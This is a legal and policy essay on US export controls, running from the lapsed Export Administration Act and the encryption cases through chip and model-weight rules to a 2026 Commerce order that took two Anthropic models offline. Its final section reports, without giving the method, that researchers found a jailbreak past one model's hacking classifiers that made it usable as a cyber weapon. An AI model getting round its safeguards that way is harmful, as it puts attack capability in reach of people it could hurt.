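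The biology policy mostly does not restrict AI. A federally funded scientist may use a computer model to design a new virus, unless the project involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The restrictions apply when someone proposes to make the virus. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group of officials to monitor developments in the computer work.

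## Encryption and the export statute that expired, 1994–2018

Officials had a general licensing statute for exports, though not for publications or experiments, but it kept expiring. The Export Administration Act of 1979 (EAA) let the Commerce Department require licenses for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. *The Export Administration Act* (Fergusson 2003) describes the act as a delegation of Congress's constitutional power over foreign commerce, so a President could not simply claim the same power when the act ended.

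The act lapsed on August 20, 1994. It was in force for about nine months of the next 24 years, but the Commerce Department kept requiring licenses and punishing companies that shipped goods without them.

### An emergency renewed every year

The executive branch asked Congress in 1977 to make the export law permanent. A House committee refused because it wanted to review such important rules periodically. Renewals then depended on Congress settling difficult arguments about trade and security. By 2003 the 1979 act had lapsed six times, for periods ranging from five days to six years, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003). (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington.)

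During each lapse, the President declared a national emergency and told Commerce to keep enforcing its export rules. President Gerald Ford had done the same under the Trading with the Enemy Act when an earlier export law lapsed in 1976. Later presidents used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which expressly covers exports. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling does not obviously threaten this use of IEEPA.

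The emergency itself was harder to defend. IEEPA requires a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. President Bill Clinton's order of August 1994 identified the threat as the expiration of the EAA, which Congress had allowed to lapse. The government could answer that the danger came from foreign buyers who would take advantage of the gap. It could also cite a report by the House committee that worked on IEEPA in 1977, which said a President could use the new law to continue the export rules if he declared an emergency because of a lapse. But neither the Senate's report nor the text of IEEPA mentioned this.

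In November 2000 Congress revived the EAA by changing its expiration date from August 20, 1994, to August 20, 2001, so on paper the act had never lapsed. President George W. Bush signed a new emergency order three days before the act expired again. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted Congress to renew the act and give export controls "a stronger statutory foundation". Congress did not, and in January 2018 the Congressional Research Service (2018) still gave IEEPA as the authority for the controls.

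### A secrecy clause without a statute

The Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, asked Commerce in July 1999 for its records of export license applications for China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Commerce released totals for each country and withheld the details. The Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold documents that a "statute" specifically exempts. The EAA, which contained such an exemption, was not in force when the exporters filed their applications or when the group made its request.

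Congress backdated the act while the lawsuit was pending, and some members wanted to protect these records. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for Commerce. Judge Judith Rogers reasoned that Congress had decided to keep export applications secret, because it had put a confidentiality clause in every version of the export law since 1949. Congress also knew that presidents issued orders to cover each lapse. Rogers cited the 1915 ruling on oil lands, which had treated Congress's long silence as consent. She added that the President's order only continued a clause that Congress had written.

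Judge Raymond Randolph dissented, summarizing the majority's position as "The statute has expired but its legislative history is good law." He pointed out that IEEPA never mentions the EAA, and that the 1977 committee report referred only to continuing regulations, which are not statutes. He thought a President could not revive an expired statute by signing an order.

Randolph's reading of the Freedom of Information Act seems better. Congress amended the exemption in 1976 because it wanted to make the basic decisions about secrecy itself, and an expired clause is weak evidence that it had made one. But his argument concerned only the secrecy of the records, and he did not say that Commerce had lost the power to require licenses.

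Congress's conduct is much stronger evidence that it consented to the licensing system than ordinary silence would be. Congress had repeatedly restored the act, a committee had discussed this use of emergency power, and the 2000 law treated six years of emergency rule as if the act had been in force. This history gives more support to a President who uses the emergency to keep existing rules running than to one who uses it to add new rules.

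### What an order could not continue

After the act expired, a President could keep the export rules in force, but not the act's provision sending appeals to a particular court. *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (D.C. Circuit, 2010) involved a Macedonian seller of sporting goods and military supplies. Commerce fined Micei $126,000 over transactions in 2003 and suspended its export privileges for five years. The department told Micei to appeal directly to the D.C. Circuit, as the expired act provided.

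Neither side had questioned this arrangement, so the judges raised the problem themselves. Judge Thomas Griffith explained that only Congress can give a lower federal court the power to hear a case. The EAA clause that gave the D.C. Circuit this power had expired with the rest of the act. IEEPA lets a President regulate many kinds of transactions. That power "might very well" be enough to continue most of the export rules, but it does not let him decide which court hears an appeal. Commerce came to agree, and the judges sent the case to a federal trial court, where most lawsuits against agencies begin.

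Micei could sue there under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), because IEEPA had no exemption from it and a President's order probably could not preserve the EAA's exemption. A company could therefore have a better chance of review when the EAA had lapsed than when it was in force. The judges did not have to decide whether an exemption applied, because Commerce did not claim one.

The D.C. Circuit also left open whether the penalty was lawful. Micei had argued that IEEPA gave BIS no authority to ban a company from exporting as a punishment, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2010). The judges ruled only on which court should hear that argument.

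### Encryption moves to Commerce

The most serious test of the emergency system came from encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The State Department had long controlled encryption software as a munition under the Arms Export Control Act, which had no expiration date. Strong encryption made it harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign communications, but banks, software companies and ordinary internet users increasingly needed it.

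In November 1996 Clinton ordered that control over nonmilitary encryption move to Commerce. The order shifted the controls from a permanent statute to one that had expired two years earlier. Clinton described the measures as "additional steps" to deal with the emergency of 1994. That emergency had until then mostly preserved Commerce's existing export rules, but now it also supported new ones.

Under Commerce's new rules, issued on December 30, encryption software still needed an export license after its author published it, while other software did not. Putting encryption source code on the internet counted as an export unless the author took adequate precautions to keep people outside the country from getting it. Exporters needed a license for every destination except Canada, with some exceptions for products that Commerce had reviewed. Anyone could still export a printed book containing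 the same code. Clinton tried to answer free speech objections in advance by stating in his order that the government was controlling what the software could do, not the information in it.

### Bernstein and Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. Officials said it was a munition. Bernstein sued in 1995, and he added the Commerce Department as a defendant when Clinton gave it control of encryption exports.

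Bernstein argued that no valid statute authorized Commerce's rules. He relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which Congress had broadened in 1994 because the Treasury had been reading it too narrowly. But the exemption does not cover exports controlled under two sections of the EAA, so that act affected what IEEPA allowed even after it expired. In *Daniel J. Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no basis for a statutory challenge to Clinton's order, but held that the rules violated the First Amendment.

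The government appealed. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled against it, two to one, in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first had to decide whether source code is a form of expression. Programmers write source code in languages such as C, which people can read. Another program must translate it into machine instructions before a computer can run it. Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely and to let colleagues test them, much as mathematicians use equations.

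The government's lawyers replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without conveying any information to its user. Fletcher thought this argument would apply too broadly. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not give the government power to license speech.

She then treated the licensing rules as a prior restraint. Commerce could refuse a license whenever it thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard so loose that officials could decide almost as they liked. The rules also failed a test that the Supreme Court had set in a 1965 case about film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*:

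- **The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.** Commerce had 90 days, but it could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Officials had to decide an appeal only "within a reasonable time".
- **A court must be able to review the decision promptly.** The rules did not allow an applicant to go to court.
- **The censor must go to court and prove its case.** Commerce could simply refuse the license.

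These requirements let the government license speech in some cases, but they limit how long an official can delay it without explaining why to a judge. Fletcher also cited evidence that companies avoided publicly criticizing the export rules because they feared how officials would treat their next application.

### Junger, and the rules of 2000

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. He lost at first in *Junger v. Daley* (1998), where the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio held that encryption source code is "inherently functional" and that the export rules were not aimed at its expressive side. The court also noted that the rules did not restrict printed code or academic discussion.

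Bernstein's victory stopped being precedent on September 30, 1999, when the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The Clinton administration had announced two weeks earlier that it would relax the rules. In January 2000, Commerce let people publish freely available encryption source code without a license if they sent the government a copy or its web address. Companies could also sell strong encryption products to most countries after a single technical review.

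The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed the ruling against Junger in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not bar the government from regulating what code does. It sent the case back to the trial judge to consider the new, relaxed rules. Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, but no appeals court ruled on whether those rules were constitutional.

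The government's retreat gave Bernstein and Junger a practical victory but left the law less settled than many accounts suggest. In the surviving appellate decision, the court held that source code is speech, but not that every license requirement for code is unlawful. Fletcher's stricter ruling is still useful as an argument, though no court has to follow it.

Bernstein's argument would be harder to apply to an AI model's weights. Fletcher relied on people writing source code for other people to read. Researchers study weights, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. The program that trains a model is ordinary source code, so the argument fits it much better.

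### The gun files

The dispute over files for 3-D-printed guns started much like Bernstein's. Defense Distributed posted the files online in 2012, and the State Department warned the group the following year that it might have exported controlled technical data without permission. The group took the files down and eventually sued. Judge Robert Pitman refused to block the department's rules while the case continued, and an appeals court upheld his decision. The department settled in June 2018 and approved the files for public release a month later.

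In 2020 the State and Commerce departments issued rules that moved control of most such files to Commerce. A federal judge in Washington state blocked the State Department's part of the change until the Ninth Circuit let it take effect in 2021. Defense Distributed had meanwhile added the State Department to a second lawsuit. In March 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas agreed with the State Department that the transfer had made the claims against the department's rules moot.

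Pitman found no sign that the department had made the change to avoid losing, because the department had been working on the change since 2015 and had published it ten months before becoming a defendant. Defense Distributed argued that the department still controlled files for fully automatic guns and silencers. Pitman answered that the complaint never mentioned those files and that the group had not asked the department for a decision on them.

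Commerce still controlled the files, but it was not a defendant. Bernstein had continued his case after a similar transfer by adding Commerce as a defendant. Pitman dismissed the gun-file claims without prejudice, so the group could refile them. A transfer between departments can therefore end a lawsuit even if the restriction continues in some form.

### What Congress settled in 2018

Congress replaced the EAA with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiration date. The D.C. Circuit later wrote that the act "legislatively confirmed" Commerce's authority over sensitive exports. Commerce no longer needed an annually renewed emergency declaration to support its ordinary licensing rules.

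ECRA's main provisions are in Title 50 of the U.S. Code:

- **Section 4811** sets out the purposes of export controls. They include limiting the spread of weapons, preserving American military superiority, protecting critical infrastructure and supporting human rights abroad.
- **Section 4813** tells the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and a list of dangerous foreign persons, and to restrict exports of those items to those persons. It also allows "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, unless another law prohibits it.
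- **Section 4817** requires a continuing process, involving several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.
- **Section 4821** exempts most decisions under the act from the APA.

Section 4817 is the closest ECRA comes to a procedure for new technologies such as AI. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would slow its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. They must also give the public a chance to comment. Commerce then decides on suitable controls and must at least require a license for exports to countries under a U.S. embargo, including an arms embargo. In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology that might qualify, including AI.

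Section 4817 lists what officials must consider but sets no threshold for when a technology becomes essential to national security. Commerce can also bypass this process by using its general powers in section 4813. Those powers would be central to later disputes over chips and AI models.

### How much a court can review

The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) showed how broad section 4813 is. Changji runs a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region. In 2020 Commerce put the company on the Entity List, its public list of foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. Commerce said Changji used forced labor, which the company denied.

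Changji had a reasonable textual argument that Congress had not allowed Commerce to list anyone for abusing human rights. Section 4813 directs Commerce to list foreign persons under one part of the act's statement of purposes, which covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different part. Judge Gregory Katsas answered that the clause on "any other action" allowed such listings. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's purposes, and nothing in the act prohibits Commerce from using the list for it.

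Section 4821 left Changji with only an ultra vires claim, which required a plain violation of a specific, clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Changji asked for an easier test because Congress had excluded only APA review. The D.C. Circuit (2022) had rejected the same argument from FedEx eleven days earlier. Katsas also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy. He quoted an earlier decision that compared an ultra vires claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in football.

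Commerce's own regulations, which require "specific and articulable facts" before it adds a company to the Entity List, gave Changji little help. Changji said that Commerce had given no such facts, but Katsas doubted that an agency acts ultra vires merely by breaking its own rules. Moloney (2025) proposes that the committee that runs the list give companies factual reasons and cite the part of ECRA it relies on, which would at least tell them what to dispute when they ask to be removed.

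When Bernstein won in 1999, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) told exporters that a constitutional claim was about the only way to get a court to review an export decision. That is still largely true under ECRA. A programmer whom Commerce stopped from publishing code could bring Bernstein's First Amendment claim, but a company that only wanted to sell a product would usually have to bring an ultra vires claim, which is much harder to win.

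## Export rules for chips, model weights and rented computing, 2025–2026

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) left the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to decide which AI activities count as exporting. In January 2025, BIS required licenses to send some model weights abroad, but in May it told its staff not to enforce that requirement. In November 2026, it repealed the requirement and began to restrict the rental of chips in foreign data centers, although it had earlier told companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity.

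### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews the executive branch for Congress. Most companies had until May 15 to comply.

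BIS had previously required licenses for chip exports to China and certain other countries. The new rule required them worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. A customer could buy computing power equivalent to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) each year without a license, by the White House's estimate (National Law Review, 2026).

The rule also gave model weights their own entry on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of items that may need an export license. The entry covered unpublished weights, with the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as Biden's reporting duty. A developer would usually have needed a license to copy such weights to a server abroad. Foreign customers could still use the model over a network, because the weights stayed with the developer.

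This control fitted ECRA fairly well. The act covers technology as well as goods, and a developer that copies weights to a foreign server is sending them abroad. BIS also used the control to address rented computing. A cloud company that let certain foreign customers train a large model had to treat the training as a warning sign and check whether the finished weights would need an export license. Because the control applied to the weights, BIS did not have to claim power over the rental.

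### A press release that counted as a rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS issued a press release calling the Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and saying that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. The web version said BIS had "announced" the rule's rescission, while the PDF said BIS had "initiated" it. The PDF was more accurate, because a published regulation remains law until the agency repeals it with another regulation, which BIS did not do for eighteen months. Some lawyers still date the rescission to 2025.

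Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release fell under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. That act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it. ECRA leaves the submission requirement in place, so Congress can vote on an export rule even when an exporter cannot get full court review.

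GAO answered in May 2026 that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so BIS had nothing to submit. But it found that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, because it applied to every exporter, applied to future conduct and changed government policy. GAO concluded that BIS should have sent the instruction to Congress first.

Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. In its full reasoning, which Warren entered into the Congressional Record (2026), GAO compares the press release with a 2018 Justice Department memorandum on prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally. The memorandum changed how prosecutors spent their time but not the law on border crossing. Commerce, by contrast, had in practice suspended licensing duties for a whole industry. It could hardly call this an internal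 matter after telling GAO that it acted to protect companies from the rule's harmful effects.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that nothing valid excused companies from complying. But GAO cannot force an agency to act, and exporters who relied on the Commerce Department's word had little reason to expect it to penalize them. The episode shows how an executive can enlarge its freedom by declining to use a power. BIS dropped a worldwide licensing system in a day, without the steps that repeal requires, and no court reviewed the decision.

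The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes the control list's separate entry for model weights among the parts that BIS removed. BIS could add such an entry again.

### A share of Nvidia's China sales

While the Diffusion Rule went unenforced, the administration was bargaining over chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold there, in return for export licenses. Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, and raised the government's share to 25 percent. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing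 Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review of license applications.

Two legal rules conflict with selling an export license for a share of revenue. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", which binds Congress as well as the President. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that a harbor charge on exported cargo violated this clause. The government called the charge a user fee, but the Court rejected that because the charge depended on the cargo's value, which is a poor measure of how much harbor service a ship uses. A charge set as a percentage of Nvidia's revenue has the same defect. ECRA separately forbids the government from charging any fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application.

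The government has a weak argument that the payment is part of a bargain and not a tax because Nvidia and AMD agreed to it. Only the government can grant the license, so it could turn almost any forbidden tax into a bargain by refusing permission until the taxpayer agreed. A better argument is that factories in Taiwan make the chips, so Nvidia arguably exports nothing "from any State" if it ships them directly to China. That might defeat the constitutional objection, but not the objection that ECRA bans fees.

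In January 2026 the administration gave the charge a more conventional form, a 25 percent tariff on the H200 and some similar chips entering the United States. Trump imposed it under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. BIS's new policy required independent testing in the United States before chips could go to China, so they would have to enter the country and incur the tariff. The 1962 law plainly allows presidents to restrict imports, but a court might still ask whether a tariff on goods that enter the country only to be re-exported is really a tax on exports.

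It is hard to see who would bring that case, because Nvidia gains access to a market worth far more than the charge, and a taxpayer or a critic in Congress would struggle to show a concrete injury. The government may also have collected very little. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

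### What needs a license under the November rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips partly because data centers there sold computing time to customers in China. One such data center company, Megaspeed, has been under criminal investigation since 2025, NPR reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

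BIS responded with an interim final rule, a kind of regulation that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies from November 19. Under its main provision, a company needs a license if all of these conditions hold:

1. The item is an advanced AI chip, or a server or related product, that American export rules cover. They cover many chips made abroad with American technology.
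2. The company exports the item, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
3. The item is going to a data center outside the United States.
4. That data center provides computing, or will provide it, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo. There are more than twenty such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
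5. The computing available to those companies exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).
6. The company making the transaction knows all this, or is aware that it is highly probable.

TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. To calculate it, take the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

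1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center therefore crosses the threshold when it provides its 758th H100. The National Law Review made the same conversion for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
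| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The threshold of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI clusters. That many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, using the 16-bit numbers common in training. The threshold is also less than half of what a customer could buy in a year without a license under the Diffusion Rule. BIS says it wants to prevent companies from running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model takes much less computing.

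If a data center in Norway owns 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company, the rented chips total about 11.1 million TPP, and the operator does not need a license under this provision. If the customer asks for another 100 chips, the total rises to about 12.7 million, and the operator needs a license before it agrees, even though every chip stays in its rack. The operator also needs a license if the extra 100 chips are at a second site and it runs the two sites as a single system.

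Chip sellers must find out whom their data center customers serve and who owns those companies. If a data center cannot or will not say, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. The rule also covers a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a Chinese company. The rule has an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exception by saying that operators serving such systems will need a license after 90 days.

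A separate provision requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. This is an ordinary export control on goods going to named countries, and it raises no special question about BIS's authority.

### Can BIS control a rental?

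The main provision is different because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces BIS's guidance on cloud computing through three advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS said that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data that a customer produces on its computers and sends abroad. In 2011 it said that a provider does not need deemed export licenses for foreign technicians who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it said that letting people use software online without downloading it is not an export of the software. The 2014 opinion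 matters for the later dispute over remote use of Anthropic's models. BIS wrote all three opinions for particular companies about particular facts, and never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

The House has passed two versions of the Remote Access Security Act, one in September 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. ECRA lets the President control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, along with some activities of Americans. The bill would add a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce finds the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to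 require a license" when someone trains a model on American chips remotely.

The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued its rule. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", reasoning that Chinese companies already needed a license to obtain the chips and should not be able to rent the same computing power instead. That reasoning explains why BIS wanted the rule but does not show that a statute authorizes it.

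The stronger legal argument for the rule is that it formally controls chips, not the rental service. BIS can block the export of a machine tool to a foreign factory that makes missiles, and on the same principle it can block the export of chips to a data center because of who will use them. ECRA also defines a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's end use or end user, even if the item doesn't move. Judges have given a broad reading to the act's clause on "any other action as is necessary", including when Changji challenged its listing over forced labor.

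How well this argument works depends on when the data center got its chips and its Chinese customers:

- **A new sale of chips.** BIS is on firm ground if the seller knows that a Chinese company will use them. The chips cross a border, and the old cloud guidance, which concerned the service, did not address this sale.
- **A new customer for old chips.** The Norwegian operator in the example has changed who uses its chips, so the statutory definition of a transfer helps BIS. The operator can reply that it is still the user, and that its customer only buys the results of the chips' work.
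- **A rental that began before the rule.** BIS says that these data centers must get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Here nobody needs to ship a chip or change its use, so it is unclear what the license would authorize. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition involved.

BIS may not need a good legal argument for regulating old rentals. A data center operator that wants next year's chips will probably comply to avoid being refused them, much as a developer may comply with a "voluntary" request.

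A chip in a Texas data center has never been exported, so the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents it there. The bill would cover that rental because it concerns a foreign person's access, wherever the chip is. It could also cover remote use of other controlled items. The IAPS paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version still defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

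A challenger would cite the bill as evidence that ECRA does not already cover rentals, but the Senate's inaction proves little by itself. IAPS says that existing controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing and that the bill would clarify BIS's authority. That description does not fully support either side. BIS's own conduct is better evidence for the challenger, because BIS, which administers the statute, told companies that it did not control rentals and asked Congress for the power to control them.

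This might be enough if a judge looked for the best reading of ECRA, but a challenger would probably have only an ultra vires claim. The part on new chip sales would almost certainly survive that claim. The requirement that existing data centers get a license is the easiest part to attack.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A court would probably accept the rule, since Commerce formally adopted it and answers to the same President, but the announcement suggests that the push to use Commerce's legal power came from outside the department.

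### The ban that BIS says already existed

BIS also claimed that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023. In October 2023, it began requiring a license to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another listed country. In the introduction to the 2026 rule, BIS says that these words had always covered both the company receiving the chips and a Chinese company that bought chips for a data center elsewhere or was the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

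Unlike the new rule, the ban that BIS reads into the old requirement depends on the customer's share of a data center. That ban would cover a Chinese company that rented all 300 chips in a small data center, even though the company would fall below the new threshold. A company that rented 10,000 of a data center's 100,000 H100s would be far above the new threshold but well below the ban's 50 percent cutoff.

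BIS's reading of "for an entity" is possible in ordinary English. If a company buys chips because one Chinese customer has agreed to rent them all, it is natural to say the company bought them for that customer. A seller who knew of such an agreement in 2024 has a weaker complaint than an operator whose Chinese customers gradually grew to 51 percent after the chips arrived.

The critics' best reply is that nobody could have known the 2023 requirement covered rentals. It did not mention them, and BIS had advised companies that computing services were outside its rules. BIS then supported a bill whose backers said the agency lacked the power to regulate rentals. The National Law Review objects that the new reading makes the ban retroactive, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". A company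 facing a penalty could argue that the Fifth Amendment requires fair warning of what the law forbids. That constitutional claim would remain available despite ECRA's limits on judicial review.

Nvidia has already changed its sales terms to exclude buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. BIS used the same threshold in its reading of the 2023 requirement. Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) cites a CNBC report, which Reuters could not verify, that Nvidia had earlier told buyers the bill would give the government broader authority over cloud access. If so, the largest seller of these chips also thought the existing law fell short.

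Public comments on the rule close on January 19, 2027, and the 90-day period for existing data centers ends about a month later. Congress may act before then, since the chip provisions proposed for the annual defense bill would permanently ban Chinese access to the most advanced chips, whether bought or used remotely. Such a law would settle most of the argument over future rentals but would not help BIS punish past ones. A company accused over a 2024 rental could cite the new law as a sign that Congress thought BIS had lacked the power.

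## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Commerce Department claimed power over the remote use of AI models five months before it restricted the rental of chips. In the letter Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, Commerce treated a person who typed a question into a model as the recipient of an export. It had never made this claim before, and it withdrew the letter after eighteen days.

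### From the release to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that Anthropic trusted to use it to defend computer systems. In April, Anthropic had withheld an earlier version from the public. According to Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, Anthropic's tests showed that the earlier version had found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and browsers.

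Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Gizmodo reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the research. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

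A "foreign person" is an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the United States. A French engineer with a green card could therefore keep using the models at Anthropic's San Francisco office, but a French colleague on a work visa could not. If remote use is an export, the words "any destination" also covered an American using the models on holiday in Paris.

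Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, and the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week before the administration made an American company cut off allied governments, it had directed that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American forces depend on. By Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had asked Lutnick to lift the restriction.

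Anthropic's staff then spent two weeks in almost daily talks with officials. On June 26 Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions. Fable 5 stayed offline.

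Lutnick's list made an export rule the basis for which American companies could use Mythos 5 in the United States. An American company does not need an export license to let its American employees use a product there, and these companies had lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. But after June 26, they regained it only if they were on the list.

On June 30 Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and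 future models. No statute requires a developer to make these promises, but Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if Anthropic broke them or if circumstances changed.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration presented the letter as a last resort. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. By his account, as summarized by Rozenshtein, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused because it cared more about keeping its consumer product on sale than about safety.

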